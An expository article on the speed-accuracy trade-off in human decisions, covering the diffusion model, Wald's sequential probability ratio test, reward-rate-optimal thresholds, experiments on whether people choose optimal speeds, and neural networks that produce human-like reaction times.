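# Speed-accuracy trade-offs and human reaction times: can a model match people without being trained on them?

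## What does a model of human reaction times have to match?

A reaction time (RT) is the time from the appearance of a stimulus to the response. Psychologists have measured reaction times since the nineteenth century, because the duration of a mental process is one of the few things about it that an outsider can record. People usually make fewer errors when they take longer over a decision. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and they use the same name for the balance a particular person strikes between speed and accuracy.

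One explanation of human reaction times is that people stop deliberating at about the point where the gain in accuracy no longer justifies taking more time. If that is correct, a model trained only to balance time against accuracy, without any human data, should be slow on the same decisions as people. In *RTify*, Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) built a neural network of this kind and reported that human-like reaction times "naturally emerge" from it. The significance of that result depends on which features of human reaction times the model has to match, since some are much easier to reproduce than others.

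### Trading accuracy for speed

The trade-off exists because a more accurate answer needs more information, which takes time to arrive. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* points out that every decision process therefore strikes some balance between speed and accuracy, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, a review by Heitz (2014), reports the trade-off in house-hunting ants, bumblebees and monkeys as well as in people.

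Heitz dates the first demonstration of the speed-accuracy trade-off in human choices to Henmon's 1911 study. Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length, asked which was longer, and sorted the answers by reaction time. Accuracy varied systematically with reaction time. Henmon only observed the trade-off, but later experimenters manipulated it, at first by asking some groups to favour speed and others accuracy.

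Most studies still ask people to be both fast and accurate, an instruction that the psychologist Ward Edwards joked a computing machine would reject as insoluble. Unless the instruction specifies how much time avoiding an error is worth, each person has to decide, and nobody knows exactly what that person was trying to maximise. Fitts addressed this problem by using points. A fast correct answer earned one point and a slow error lost one. In the speed condition, a slow correct answer lost half a point and a fast error lost a tenth of a point. Fitts swapped those two penalties in the accuracy condition. People adjusted both their speed and their accuracy in response to the points, even without verbal instructions.

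### The random-dot task

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from a single task, in which a person watches a cloud of flickering dots on a screen. Some of the dots move together, to the left or to the right, while the rest jump about at random, and the viewer has to report the common direction. The difficulty depends on the coherence, which is the share of dots that move together. The direction is fairly plain at 50% coherence and barely visible at 5%. The task suits the study of timing because no single moment of the display reveals the answer, so the viewer has to gather evidence and decide when to stop.

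Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) used this task to show the trade-off in *The Diffusion Decision Model*. Before each block of 96 trials, they told 14 students to answer either as quickly or as accurately as possible. The accuracy instruction lengthened median reaction times by 120 to 200 milliseconds and, depending on the coherence, raised accuracy by zero to six percentage points. The students slowed down considerably for a rather small gain in accuracy, and a model can reproduce the direction of this trade-off without reproducing its size.

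### From evidence to a response

Researchers split a reaction time into decision time, spent weighing evidence, and non-decision time, spent registering the dots and pressing a key. Ratcliff and McKoon put non-decision time at 0.41 to 0.46 seconds across their three experiments. In the first, average reaction times ran from about 0.55 to 0.66 seconds, so well over half of the reaction time was non-decision time, and a model of deciding has to account for the rest.

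Deciding and moving are less separate in the brain than in theory, because people apparently start preparing the movement before they have finished deciding. Dmochowski and Norcia (2015), in *Cortical Components of Reaction-Time during Perceptual Decisions in Humans*, recorded electrical brain activity during the random-dot task and found that signals which seemed to come from the motor system were already rising while evidence was still accumulating.

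The standard account of decision time is evidence accumulation: the decision-maker adds up noisy samples of evidence until the total reaches a threshold. The idea grew out of wartime statistics, where Abraham Wald worked out how to test a batch of goods with as few samples as possible, and in 1960 Stone turned it into a model of human choice. Its best-known form is the diffusion model, which treats a choice between two options as a single running total, *y*, that drifts towards one of two thresholds. *Semantic influences on object detection* writes the rule for each tiny slice of time d*t* as

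d*y* = *v* d*t* + d*n*

Here *v* is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds up, and d*n* is random noise with mean zero and variance *s*²d*t*. Easier stimuli have higher drift rates. The thresholds are +*A* for one answer and −*A* for the other.

Suppose a quarter of the dots are moving right. The total starts at zero, halfway between the thresholds, and changes with each new frame. The dots that move together push it up on average, but the other dots land at random, and on some frames more of them shift left than right, so the total falls. After a tenth of a second it might well be below zero, and if the thresholds were very close to zero, the viewer would already have wrongly chosen "left". Thresholds further out give the steady push time to outweigh the noise, and the total reaches +*A*, the threshold for "right", after, say, 250 milliseconds. Adding 420 milliseconds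 of non-decision time gives a reaction time of 670 milliseconds.

Waiting improves accuracy because the signal grows faster than the noise. With no threshold, the total after time *t* averages *vt*, while the typical size of the noise is *s*√*t*. The ratio of signal to noise therefore grows with the square root of time, so the first tenth of a second improves it more than the fifth tenth does. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, notes that under reasonable assumptions, accumulating evidence to a threshold is optimal, meaning that it reaches a chosen accuracy in the shortest average time.

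The threshold controls the trade-off, and a simple version of the model shows how steeply. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, measure the drift rate and the threshold in units of the noise, which amounts to setting *s* to 1, and derive

proportion correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*Av*))

mean decision time = (*A*/*v*) tanh(*Av*)

With a drift rate of 1 and time measured in seconds, a threshold of 0.55 gives 75% correct and a mean decision time of 0.28 seconds. Raising the threshold to 0.83 gives 84% correct but doubles the mean decision time to 0.56 seconds. Whether the extra nine percentage points of accuracy justify the delay depends on the value of a second, which the formulas don't include.

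### Six regularities, from weak to strong

People respond more slowly and less accurately to harder stimuli. In Ratcliff and McKoon's first experiment, accuracy fell from 94% at the highest coherence to 58% at the lowest, and mean reaction time rose by about 110 milliseconds. Nearly any model that keeps sampling until it has good enough evidence will reproduce this pattern, but many image-recognition networks do not. Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) observe in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* that standard convolutional networks spend the same amount of computation on every image, easy or hard, and give the same answer each time.

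Time pressure brings errors. This is not much harder to reproduce, since a model needs only some setting that makes it stop earlier.

Matching the shape of the reaction time distribution is more demanding. When one person makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times, the distribution is skewed to the right, with a quick rise to a peak and a long tail of slow responses. The diffusion model produces this skew without any special assumption, because the same drop in drift rate delays a slow decision much more than a fast one. Ratcliff and McKoon found that harder stimuli shifted and stretched the distribution but hardly changed its shape.

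Errors tend to be slower than correct responses when the task is hard or the experimenter stresses accuracy, and faster when the task is easy or the experimenter stresses speed. This pattern has ruled out several theories. One early proposal was that people mix careful decisions with quick guesses, which would make errors fast on average. Another was that people guess when an internal timer runs out, which would make errors slow. Heitz points out that neither can produce both results. The original diffusion model also fails, because correct and wrong answers take the same average time when its thresholds are equally far from the starting point and its drift rate is constant.

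Roger Ratcliff fixed this part of the model in 1978 by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate the effect with an example in which all responses take 400 milliseconds and 5% are wrong on good trials, while all take 600 milliseconds and 20% are wrong on bad trials. Most of the errors come from the bad trials, so the average error takes 560 milliseconds and the average correct response about 490. Variation in the starting point produces fast errors instead, because a total that happens to begin near the wrong threshold often reaches it, and does so early. With both kinds of variation, the model can reproduce slow or fast errors. But the researcher estimates the amount of variation from the human data, and a model that never uses such data would have to set it another way. A threshold that falls during the decision also makes errors slow, and it may be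 the better policy when difficulty varies.

Then there is the number of options. Reaction time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, a finding known as Hick's law after the psychologist William Edmund Hick:

RT = *a* + *b* log₂ *n*

where *n* is the number of equally likely options and *a* and *b* are constants. Going from two options to four adds about as much time as going from four to eight. The two-choice diffusion model has nothing to offer here, and Krajbich describes its extension to several options as less well understood. The law makes a good test of a trained network, because an objective that charges for time and errors contains no term for the number of options. If the logarithm appears, the network has found it on its own.

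In the most detailed test, a model has to put individual images in the same order as people do, since some pictures are reliably slow for most people and others reliably fast. Matching the average for each level of difficulty is not enough. The diffusion model cannot be tested this way on its own because it cannot take an image as input, as *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* notes. Someone has to supply a drift rate for every picture. A neural network can work from the picture directly. *Explaining Features of Simple Human Decisions Using Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), the dissertation that introduced the network RTNet, compared the network with 60 people on individual images of digits and found that its reaction times correlated with theirs.

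However, reaction times for single images can include time spent on things other than recognition. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses 514,200 human trials in which people classified small photographs by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture. Median times were one to two seconds. Finding the label and moving the mouse plausibly took about a second of that, and a model of recognition should not be expected to predict this part.

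### Why averages are easy and distributions are hard

Very different distributions can have the same mean, so a model can match mean reaction times and still get their distribution wrong. Roitman and Shadlen trained monkeys on the random-dot task, and Palmer and colleagues' simple diffusion model closely fitted the monkeys' mean reaction times and accuracy across the levels of coherence. But Ratcliff and McKoon report that when Ditterich examined the full distributions in the same data, they were nearly symmetrical, without the long right tail that the diffusion model requires.

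Six levels of coherence yield six mean reaction times and six accuracies, and Palmer and colleagues need only three free parameters to predict all 12: the threshold, the non-decision time, and a constant that converts coherence into drift rate. Ratcliff and McKoon set a harder test. They divided the correct responses at each level into six groups by speed, did the same with the errors, and used 11 free parameters to fit the share of responses in every group, which makes 66 independent quantities.

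Distributions also show why a response was slow. If average reaction time rises by 100 milliseconds, the evidence may have become weaker or the person may have become more cautious, and the average alone is not enough to tell which. Under the diffusion model, weaker evidence (a lower drift rate) delays the slow end of the distribution about four times as much as the fast end, while more caution (a higher threshold) delays it only about twice as much. The difference matters for any claim about the speed-accuracy trade-off, because caution is the part that the decision-maker controls.

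A network's response time is counted in steps, which have no natural length in milliseconds. Researchers can scale the steps to fit human reaction times and add a constant for non-decision time, which gives networks extra freedom when only averages are compared. Neither adjustment changes a correlation coefficient. A high correlation between a network's steps and human mean times therefore shows that the two rise and fall together, but not whether the network matches the skew of human reaction times or the timing of errors.

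### Fitted to people, or compared with them afterwards

The successes of the diffusion model come almost entirely from fitting. Researchers adjust its drift rates, threshold and non-decision time until its output matches the human data as closely as possible. A good fit, particularly to 66 quantities at once, shows that accumulation to a threshold can produce human reaction times. But it doesn't explain why the threshold has that value, because researchers chose the value to fit the human data. To support the claim that reaction times follow from balancing time against accuracy, researchers need a model whose stopping rule comes from that balance alone, and whose reaction times they compare with human ones only after training.

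Cheng and colleagues did both with the same architecture. They trained a recurrent network, which updates its internal state step by step, to recognise objects. They then froze it and attached a small module that accumulates evidence and determines when to stop. In one version, they trained the module to make its stopping times correlate with human reaction times, image by image. In the other, they used no human times and penalised the module for taking long. The fitted version reached a correlation of 0.51 with the human data and the unfitted version 0.40. Squaring these correlations shows that the fitted version accounts for about 26% of the variation between images and the unfitted version about 16%. Only the unfitted result bears on the claim that a model can match people without being trained on their reaction times. Its 16% is respectable for such a model, but leaves most of the differences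 between images unexplained.

Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) had earlier trained networks on visual tasks, also without using human reaction times. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, they derived a reaction-time measure from these networks and found that it followed human patterns across four tasks.

Some models are only partly fitted to human data. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, researchers trained RTNet on its task in the ordinary way, then tuned two parameters that controlled its level of performance to match average human data. Agreement with people on average performance is therefore not evidence for the model, because the tuning produced it. Agreement about which images are hard would still be evidence, because two parameters cannot hold that much information about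 individual images. The same caution applies to a network with a time penalty if the researcher chooses the size of the penalty after looking at human reaction times.

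## What is the best stopping rule when every decision is equally hard?

If human reaction times come from balancing time against accuracy, researchers should be able to calculate the best balance and compare people with it. The calculation is simplest when every decision in a series is equally hard and the decision-maker knows how hard it is. Statisticians showed in the 1940s that the best rule in this case is to accumulate evidence until it reaches a fixed threshold, as in the diffusion model. The height of the threshold depends on how important it is to save time and avoid errors.

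### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 60% of the time or one that lands heads 40% of the time, and someone has to find out which by flipping it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the whole sequence of flips is with the 60% coin as with the 40% coin. Each head multiplies this ratio by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. Adding is easier than multiplying, so we can track the ratio's logarithm instead, adding ln 1.5, or about 0.405, for each head and subtracting the same amount for each tail.

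Under Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the flipper continues until this total reaches a fixed positive or negative value, which depends on the accuracy required. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, so the total has to reach ln 19, about 2.94. A lead of seven heads gives only 2.84, so the flipper stops when either side leads by eight. The total is then 3.24, which corresponds to 96% accuracy. Reaching it takes 37 flips on average.

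*A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) shows that, for coins of this kind, only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. Fifty heads and 42 tails are exactly as good evidence as eight heads in a row. The nearly even split in the longer sequence doesn't weaken the evidence, because a nearly fair coin is not one of the two possibilities.

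The alternative to Wald's test is to choose the number of samples in advance. Lehmann (2012), in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*, gives an example of testing whether an event happens 5% or 17% of the time, with error probabilities of 5% and 10%. A fixed sample needs 57 observations, while the sequential test needs about 30 on average. The sequential test needs fewer because it stops early when the evidence is clear.

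### Why no other rule is faster

Wald devised the test in April 1943, and George Barnard developed the same theory independently. According to *Testing randomness* (2019), Wald's first argument for the test's efficiency ignored overshoot, the amount by which the last sample carries the total past the threshold (in the coin example, the threshold was 2.94 and the total reached 3.24). Wald and Wolfowitz gave the full proof in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948).

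Their theorem applies when the samples are independent and all come from the same distribution, which is one of two that the decision-maker knows exactly. Any other stopping rule whose two error probabilities are no larger than those of Wald's test needs at least as many samples on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) call this "unexpectedly strong", because one might have expected some rule to save samples under one hypothesis by using more under the other.

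The proof begins by assigning a penalty to each sample and each error, although the theorem itself involves no penalties. At any moment, the decision-maker assigns some probability to the first hypothesis. The expected penalty for stopping is the chance of an error times the penalty for an error. It is small when the probability of the first hypothesis is near 0 or 1 and larger in between. Continuing adds at least the penalty for one more sample, however sure the decision-maker is. Stopping is therefore better near 0 and 1, and if the penalty per sample is small enough, continuing is better in the middle. This gives two cut-off probabilities, one for each answer.

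The best cut-offs also stay the same as sampling goes on. Lehmann argues that the effort spent on past samples cannot be recovered, so it should not affect the choice. The supply of new samples is unlimited, and each is as informative on average as the last. Only the probability has changed, so the original cut-offs are still best. Each cut-off corresponds to a fixed value of the running total, so the best rule is Wald's test.

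The last step is to prove the result without relying on particular penalties for errors and samples. For any pair of thresholds on opposite sides of zero, there are penalties for which those thresholds minimize the expected total penalty. A rival that made no more errors and used fewer samples on average would have a lower total, so no such rival can exist. To get the result for each hypothesis separately, *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003) chooses a starting probability very close to 0 or 1, so that almost all the expected sampling penalty comes from one hypothesis.

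Pabbaraju and colleagues give a more concrete proof for the coin case. They draw a grid with a cell for every possible count of heads and tails, and describe a stopping rule by marking the cells where it stops. They then turn an arbitrary rule into the fixed-lead rule through a series of small changes, without raising the combined penalty for errors and flips by more than an arbitrarily small amount. Their proof also shows that a range of penalties per flip gives the same best lead, so an observer who sees someone stop at a lead of eight can infer only roughly what penalty that person places on each flip.

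The theorem holds only under strict conditions. Lehmann considers the 60% and 40% coins again, with error probabilities of half a percent. A fixed sample needs 160 flips. If the coin is fair, which the test does not allow for, the sequential test takes 170 on average, so its advantage disappears. When the coherence of random dots changes from trial to trial, the evidence may likewise be weaker than the viewer expects, and the best threshold may then change over time. Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli*, point out that most everyday decisions break at least one of the conditions, and that stopping at fixed thresholds can then be anything from close to optimal to arbitrarily bad.

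### From Wald's test to the diffusion model

Stone's 1960 model treated a person making a quick choice as if they were running Wald's test on a stream of sensory samples. In Donald Laming's 1968 version, which built on Stone's, a person makes a series of brief observations, each of which adds a little information, and responds when the total reaches one of two thresholds. Ward Edwards had already worked out in 1965 which thresholds a person should choose, given the penalties for delay and errors. Researchers could therefore ask whether people's thresholds were good, as well as what they were.

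People watching dots may not need to calculate likelihood ratios to carry out Wald's test, as Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006) show in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*. If the samples follow a bell curve with mean *A* when the dots move right and −*A* when they move left, with the same variance *c*², then the log-likelihood ratio of a sample is the sample multiplied by 2*A*/*c*². Adding up the raw evidence therefore gives the same total as adding up log-likelihood ratios, only on a different scale. A brain that simply accumulates motion signals can carry out the test without representing any probabilities, although it would still have to find a good threshold.

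As the samples become shorter and more frequent, the jagged running total turns into the diffusion model. In this limit the total moves continuously and cannot jump past a threshold, so there is no overshoot. Bogacz and colleagues write *A* for the drift rate, *c* for the noise and *z* for the threshold, in place of the earlier *v*, *s* and *A*. In their notation, and with the noise no longer fixed at 1, the earlier formulas give the error rate (ER) and the mean decision time (DT) as

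ER = 1 / (1 + exp(2*Az*/*c*²))

DT = (*z*/*A*) tanh(*Az*/*c*²)

The quantity 2*Az*/*c*² is the threshold measured as a log-likelihood ratio, so the first formula only converts odds into an error rate. Setting it to 2.94 gives 5% errors, as in Wald's test. In the second formula, *z*/*A* is the time the total would take to reach the threshold without noise. The tanh factor, which equals 1 − 2ER, shortens this time because noise sometimes carries the total to a threshold early.

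### Two ways to set the threshold

Wald's test is the fastest way to reach a given accuracy, but the theorem does not determine which accuracy to aim for. That depends on the objective, and Bogacz and colleagues analyse several objectives.

The best rule is to accumulate evidence to a fixed threshold, as the diffusion model does, for any objective that depends only on the error rate and the mean decision time and gets worse as decisions get longer. Whatever error rate another rule achieves, the diffusion model can match it at least as quickly, so with the right threshold it does at least as well on the objective. Therefore only the height of a person's threshold, not the fact that it is fixed, can reveal which of these objectives they are pursuing.

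The older of the two main objectives is Bayes risk, the quantity that the proof of the theorem minimises. With the price of an error set to 1, it is

Bayes risk = ER + λ DT

where λ is the time cost, measured in errors per second. If λ is 0.5, two seconds of deliberation cost as much as one error. Edwards showed that the best threshold satisfies

2*A*² / (λ*c*²) = 4*Az*/*c*² + exp(2*Az*/*c*²) − exp(−2*Az*/*c*²)

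The right-hand side grows steadily with *z*, so each λ has exactly one best threshold. A smaller λ penalizes time less and so raises the threshold. Cheng and colleagues used a similar penalty on time to train their network.

Bayes risk can't explain how fast people respond without a value for λ. An experimenter can set λ by charging people money for errors and time. Otherwise, researchers have to estimate it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and they can then account for a wide range of speeds by choosing a suitable λ.

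Reward rate avoids this problem. It is the number of correct, rewarded responses per unit of total time:

RR = (1 − ER) / (DT + *T*₀ + *D* + ER × *D*ₚ)

Here *T*₀ is the non-decision time, *D* is the wait between a response and the next stimulus, and *D*ₚ is any extra wait that the experimenter imposes after an error. The experimenter chooses the waits, and the formula contains no weight for the researcher to adjust. Writing *D*total for the sum *D* + *D*ₚ + *T*₀, Bogacz and colleagues find that the best threshold satisfies

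exp(2*Az*/*c*²) − 1 = (2*A*²/*c*²)(*D*total − *z*/*A*)

This equation also has exactly one solution, which a computer can find easily, though no simple formula gives it directly.

Maximising reward rate also penalises time, but the task determines the penalty. A person who spends another second on this decision loses the rewards they could have earned in that second on later ones. When errors bring no extra wait, the threshold that maximises reward rate also minimises Bayes risk with λ set to the highest reward rate the person could achieve.

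### A worked example

Take a drift rate of 1, noise of 1 and two seconds of other time per trial, made up of non-decision time and waiting, with no extra delay after errors. The formulas give these results for five thresholds:

| Threshold | Errors | Mean decision time | Rewards per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess at once) | 50% | 0 s | 0.250 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 0.09 s | 0.309 |
| 0.65 | 21% | 0.37 s | 0.331 |
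| 1.0 | 12% | 0.76 s | 0.319 |
| 1.47 | 5% | 1.32 s | 0.286 |

The threshold that maximizes earnings is very close to 0.65. It leads to about one wrong answer in five, which is a high error rate compared with most laboratory tasks. Someone who insisted on 95% accuracy would earn 14% less. Errors reduce earnings fairly little here because a wrong answer loses only the reward for that trial, and another trial follows two seconds later. The equivalent time penalty is 0.331, which means that each second of deliberation cancels about a third of the reward for a correct answer.

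Thresholds of 0.3 and 1.0 are equally far from the best one, but the lower threshold loses nearly 7% of the best reward rate and the higher one loses less than 4%. Over an hour, deciding too hastily loses roughly 80 rewards and deciding too carefully roughly 45. Bogacz and colleagues prove that setting the threshold too high always loses less reward than setting it too low by the same amount, whatever the difficulty and the delays.

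Reward rate changes more steeply below the best threshold than above it, so people learning by trial and error can more easily notice that they should slow down when their threshold is too low. For the same reason, a person who is unsure where the best threshold lies should aim a little high. Someone who sets a threshold above the optimum may therefore still be trying to maximise reward rate, which makes it harder to show that people care about accuracy for its own sake.

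The best threshold also depends on difficulty, and the best policy spends longest on decisions of intermediate difficulty. These examples keep the two seconds of other time and the noise of 1, and use the best threshold for each drift rate. On an easy task with a drift rate of 3, the best policy takes 0.18 seconds per decision and makes 3% errors. With a drift rate of 1, it takes 0.37 seconds, as before. Halving the drift rate to 0.5 brings the decision time back down to 0.19 seconds, with 39% errors, because the evidence is too poor to be worth waiting for more. With no evidence at all, the best policy is to guess immediately.

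When every decision is equally hard, the optimal decision-maker is slowest on tasks of middling difficulty. This is compatible with the finding that people are slower on harder stimuli, because that finding usually comes from experiments that mix easy and hard trials, where nobody can choose a threshold for each trial in advance. With one threshold for all trials, the diffusion model also takes longer on the harder ones.

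### The optimal performance curve

Testing whether a person's threshold is optimal seems to require estimates of the drift rate, the noise and the threshold, none of which anyone can observe directly. Bogacz and colleagues found a way around this. The formulas for error rate and decision time work in reverse, so the two measured quantities determine the two combinations of parameters that matter:

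*z*/*A* = DT / (1 − 2ER)

(*A*/*c*)² = [(1 − 2ER) / (2DT)] × ln((1 − ER)/ER)

Putting these into the equation for the best threshold removes the drift rate, the noise and the threshold altogether. The result is the optimal performance curve:

DT / *D*total = 1 / [ 1/(ER × ln((1 − ER)/ER)) + 1/(1 − 2ER) ]

The left side is decision time as a fraction of the other time in a trial, including any extra delay after errors, and the right side depends only on the error rate. The curve has no free parameter, so anyone who maximises reward rate with a diffusion process should fall on it, however hard the task. The curve starts at zero for perfect accuracy, peaks at about 20% when the error rate is about 18%, and returns to zero at 50% errors, where the person is guessing.

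If everything in a trial besides the decision takes two seconds, a person who makes 5% errors should spend 0.25 seconds deciding. The best decision time is 0.38 seconds at 18% errors and 0.18 seconds at 40%. Someone who makes 5% errors and takes half a second to decide is being too cautious for the task, and a researcher can conclude this without fitting a drift rate or a threshold.

Minimising Bayes risk produces a similar curve, with its peak at an error rate of 13.5%. But the longest decision time on that curve is 0.136/λ seconds, where λ is the unknown weight given to time. A researcher who can choose λ freely can therefore raise the curve to fit slow participants. The reward-rate curve cannot be adjusted this way, so its prediction is much riskier and more informative.

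In practice the test depends on some assumptions. Measured reaction times include non-decision time, which experimenters have to estimate and subtract. The curve also assumes the simplest diffusion model. If the drift rate or the starting point varies from trial to trial, as in the versions that fit human data best, the model no longer predicts a single curve. Bogacz and colleagues calculate that variation in drift rate lowers the curve and variation in the starting point raises it.

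### What the theory predicts

People should decide more slowly and accurately when the wait between trials is longer. If the other time in the worked example rises from two seconds to ten, the best threshold rises from 0.65 to about 1.45 and the error rate falls from 21% to 5%. Chances to earn something now come less often, so it is worth spending longer on each one. The prediction is useful because the stimuli stay exactly the same and only the gap between trials changes.

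A less obvious prediction concerns delays after errors. A task with a two-second wait after every response should produce the same error rate and mean reaction time as one with a half-second wait after every response and another 1.5 seconds after errors. Many people would guess that the penalty makes errors worse and calls for more caution. It does make errors worse, but the shorter ordinary wait also makes rushing more attractive, and the two effects cancel exactly. The average time per reward is

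(DT + *T*₀ + *D* + ER × *D*ₚ) / (1 − ER) = (DT + *D*total) / (1 − ER) − *D*ₚ

The last term is constant, so the threshold that minimises the expression depends only on *D*total. This holds for any decision process, including those that don't involve diffusion.

In *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010) tested both predictions, as well as the performance curve and the match between fitted and optimal thresholds. The results across all participants supported only some of these.

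When one answer is correct more often than the other, the theory also gives the best starting point. Edwards showed that the total should begin closer to the more likely answer, at a distance from zero set by the prior odds. If that answer is likely enough, the starting point passes the best threshold, and a person earns the most by giving that answer on every trial without looking at the stimulus. In the worked example, this happens once one answer is correct about 76% of the time.

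If both answers are equally likely and difficulty is constant, correct and wrong responses should also take the same time, whatever the objective is. In the coin example, a lead of eight is equally good evidence whenever it occurs, so a flipper who stops at that lead is right 96% of the time, whether the sequence was short or long. Since the chance of an error is the same at every duration, correct and wrong responses must have the same distribution of times, not just the same average.

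The slow and fast errors described earlier violate this prediction. Shvartsman and colleagues call this mismatch the most notable empirical shortcoming of models based on Wald's test. Letting the drift rate and starting point vary randomly between trials fixes the fit but moves the model away from the optimal rule, because this variation doesn't help a person whose task never changes.

The variation may still be useful outside the experiment. Bogacz and colleagues (2006) suggest that the drift rate varies because attention wanders to other possible sources of reward, and that the starting point varies because people react to recent runs of stimuli, which would often be informative in natural settings. Both explanations are plausible, but neither follows from the mathematics of the task. A network that learned the optimal rule perfectly on trials of constant difficulty would give correct and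 wrong answers equally quickly, so it would not match people.

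## Do people choose the speed that earns the most?

People adjust their speed in the direction that would earn them more, but in most experiments they decide more slowly than would maximise their reward rate. Some get close to the best speed in a single session, and more do so after days of practice or when the task moves at a slower pace.

Experimenters usually test this by awarding money or points for each correct answer, often in blocks of fixed duration, so that slower decisions leave time for fewer trials. They then fit the diffusion model to each person's answers and calculate which threshold would have earned the most, given that person's drift rate and non-decision time. Someone with poor eyesight or slow fingers can therefore still have the best threshold for them.

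### Paying for correct answers

In 2009, Patrick Simen and colleagues published an early test in which nine people each completed many trials, with waits of half a second, one second or two seconds between them. Bogacz and colleagues report that these people raised their thresholds when the wait was longer. The thresholds correlated strongly with those that would earn the most, but were too high on average. Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018) note in *Optimal or not; depends on the task* that people were roughly optimal only with the two-second wait.

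Bogacz and colleagues collected less data per person but tested 80 people. Twenty of them judged the direction of moving dots at 11% coherence, in five blocks of seven minutes. The other 60 judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a ten-by-ten grid, in ten blocks of four minutes. Easy blocks showed 40 or 60 asterisks and difficult ones 47 or 53. A correct answer earned one cent, and the best earner in each group of 20 won $100. In three conditions, the wait after a response was 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds. In a fourth, it was 0.5 seconds, plus another 1.5 seconds after an error.

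With longer waits, people in both experiments slowed down and made fewer errors, as the theory predicts. But they did not treat the fourth condition as equivalent to a constant two-second wait. Reaction times differed between these two conditions in both experiments, while error rates differed only in the dot experiment.

People's thresholds were again correlated with the thresholds that earn the most, but were too high on average, most clearly when the waits were short. As the error rate increased, decision times rose and then fell, roughly following the optimal performance curve. They peaked at error rates of 15% to 20%, close to the predicted 18%, but were longer than optimal.

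The top 30% of earners, however, had decision times that were statistically indistinguishable from the optimal performance curve, except at error rates below 5%. In the asterisk experiment, the better-earning half also treated the two-second wait and the error penalty as equivalent, and their thresholds differed significantly from the optimal thresholds in only one of eight conditions. Bogacz and colleagues conclude that a substantial subset of people maximise reward rate.

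This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the researchers selected people by how much they earned, which is what the theory says people maximise. If everyone had picked a threshold at random, some would have landed near the best one by luck and tended to earn more, so the top earners would still have looked close to optimal. The researchers reply that the predictions also assume the diffusion model, and that a different decision process would have a different best trade-off. That is a fair defence of the diffusion model, but it doesn't show that the top earners were aiming for the highest reward rate. The response to longer waits is better evidence because it appeared in the whole sample. People who earned more than the median adjusted in only about 20 trials.

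Other experiments have varied the payoffs instead of the waits. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, people lowered their thresholds when correct answers earned more and raised them when errors were penalised more, as a model that maximises reward rate would. *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* (2026) describes a game in which players watched a pigeon take steps and had 600 steps to use in each block. Watching for longer used more steps. Players could gain coins for correct answers and lose coins or steps for errors. Because the number of steps was fixed, the coins earned in a block measured the reward rate. Players adjusted their stopping rules when the payoffs changed. These findings show that people respond to incentives in a sensible direction, but they could do so and still be much too slow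 or too fast to earn the most.

### Practice, age and guidance

If people find a good threshold by trial and error, they may need more than an hour. In *Acquisition of decision making criteria* (2010), Balci, Simen and colleagues paid 17 people two cents per correct answer over 13 to 15 daily sessions. Each session had five-minute blocks of the random-dot task at 0%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% coherence, with an average wait of one second between trials.

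People began too cautiously and sped up. After about five sessions, their decision times at the three higher coherences had reached the optimal performance curve. Accuracy hardly changed, because people became better at seeing the motion as they lowered their thresholds. In the later sessions, they earned about 98% of the maximum reward rate at these coherences. They seem to have used a single threshold for all three, which reduced their reward rate very little because the best thresholds were similar.

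People can earn 98% of the maximum reward rate without a very precise threshold. In the earlier worked example, the best mean decision time is 0.37 seconds, but anyone who averages between 0.19 and 0.64 seconds earns at least 98% of the maximum. The stronger evidence from Balci and colleagues is that decision times themselves converged on the curve, although modest departures from it could go undetected in a sample of 17.

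Even after practice, people earned less than they could have at low coherence. When no dots moved together, they still spent time looking instead of guessing at once, and earned 78% of the maximum possible. At 4% coherence they earned 90%. Nobody had told them that some blocks contained no signal, so they may have believed they would eventually learn to see one. Some people did guess on some trials, as shown by a separate early peak in their reaction times, at about the time they needed to notice that dots had appeared.

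Older adults are further from the best threshold than younger adults. Evans and colleagues summarise two studies by Starns and Ratcliff. In the 2010 study, both age groups were too cautious overall, but the younger adults came close to the optimum. In the 2012 study, with a wait of only 0.4 seconds, younger adults were too cautious in most conditions and older adults in all of them.

The 2012 study also gave people blocks at three difficulty levels. *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* (Taylor, Brown and Evans, 2025) reports that people became too cautious as the task got harder. This is a more serious failure than setting the threshold a little too high at every difficulty, because the best policy is to spend less time when the evidence is very poor.

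People may be too cautious because they don't know that they would earn more by speeding up. Evans and Brown tested this in 2017 by giving some people feedback on each answer, others an additional summary of their recent performance, and others a summary with advice on how to change their speed. People who received advice came close to the best threshold. Taylor and colleagues point out that even these people remained slightly too cautious, so ignorance seems to explain much, but not all, of the excess caution.

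### Do people know what they are maximising?

In theory, the best speed depends on whether a block has a fixed duration or a fixed number of trials. If a block lasts 60 seconds, people earn the most points by maximising reward rate. If it lasts 40 trials, they can earn the most by being extremely careful and taking as long as they need. Many researchers have used only timed blocks for this reason.

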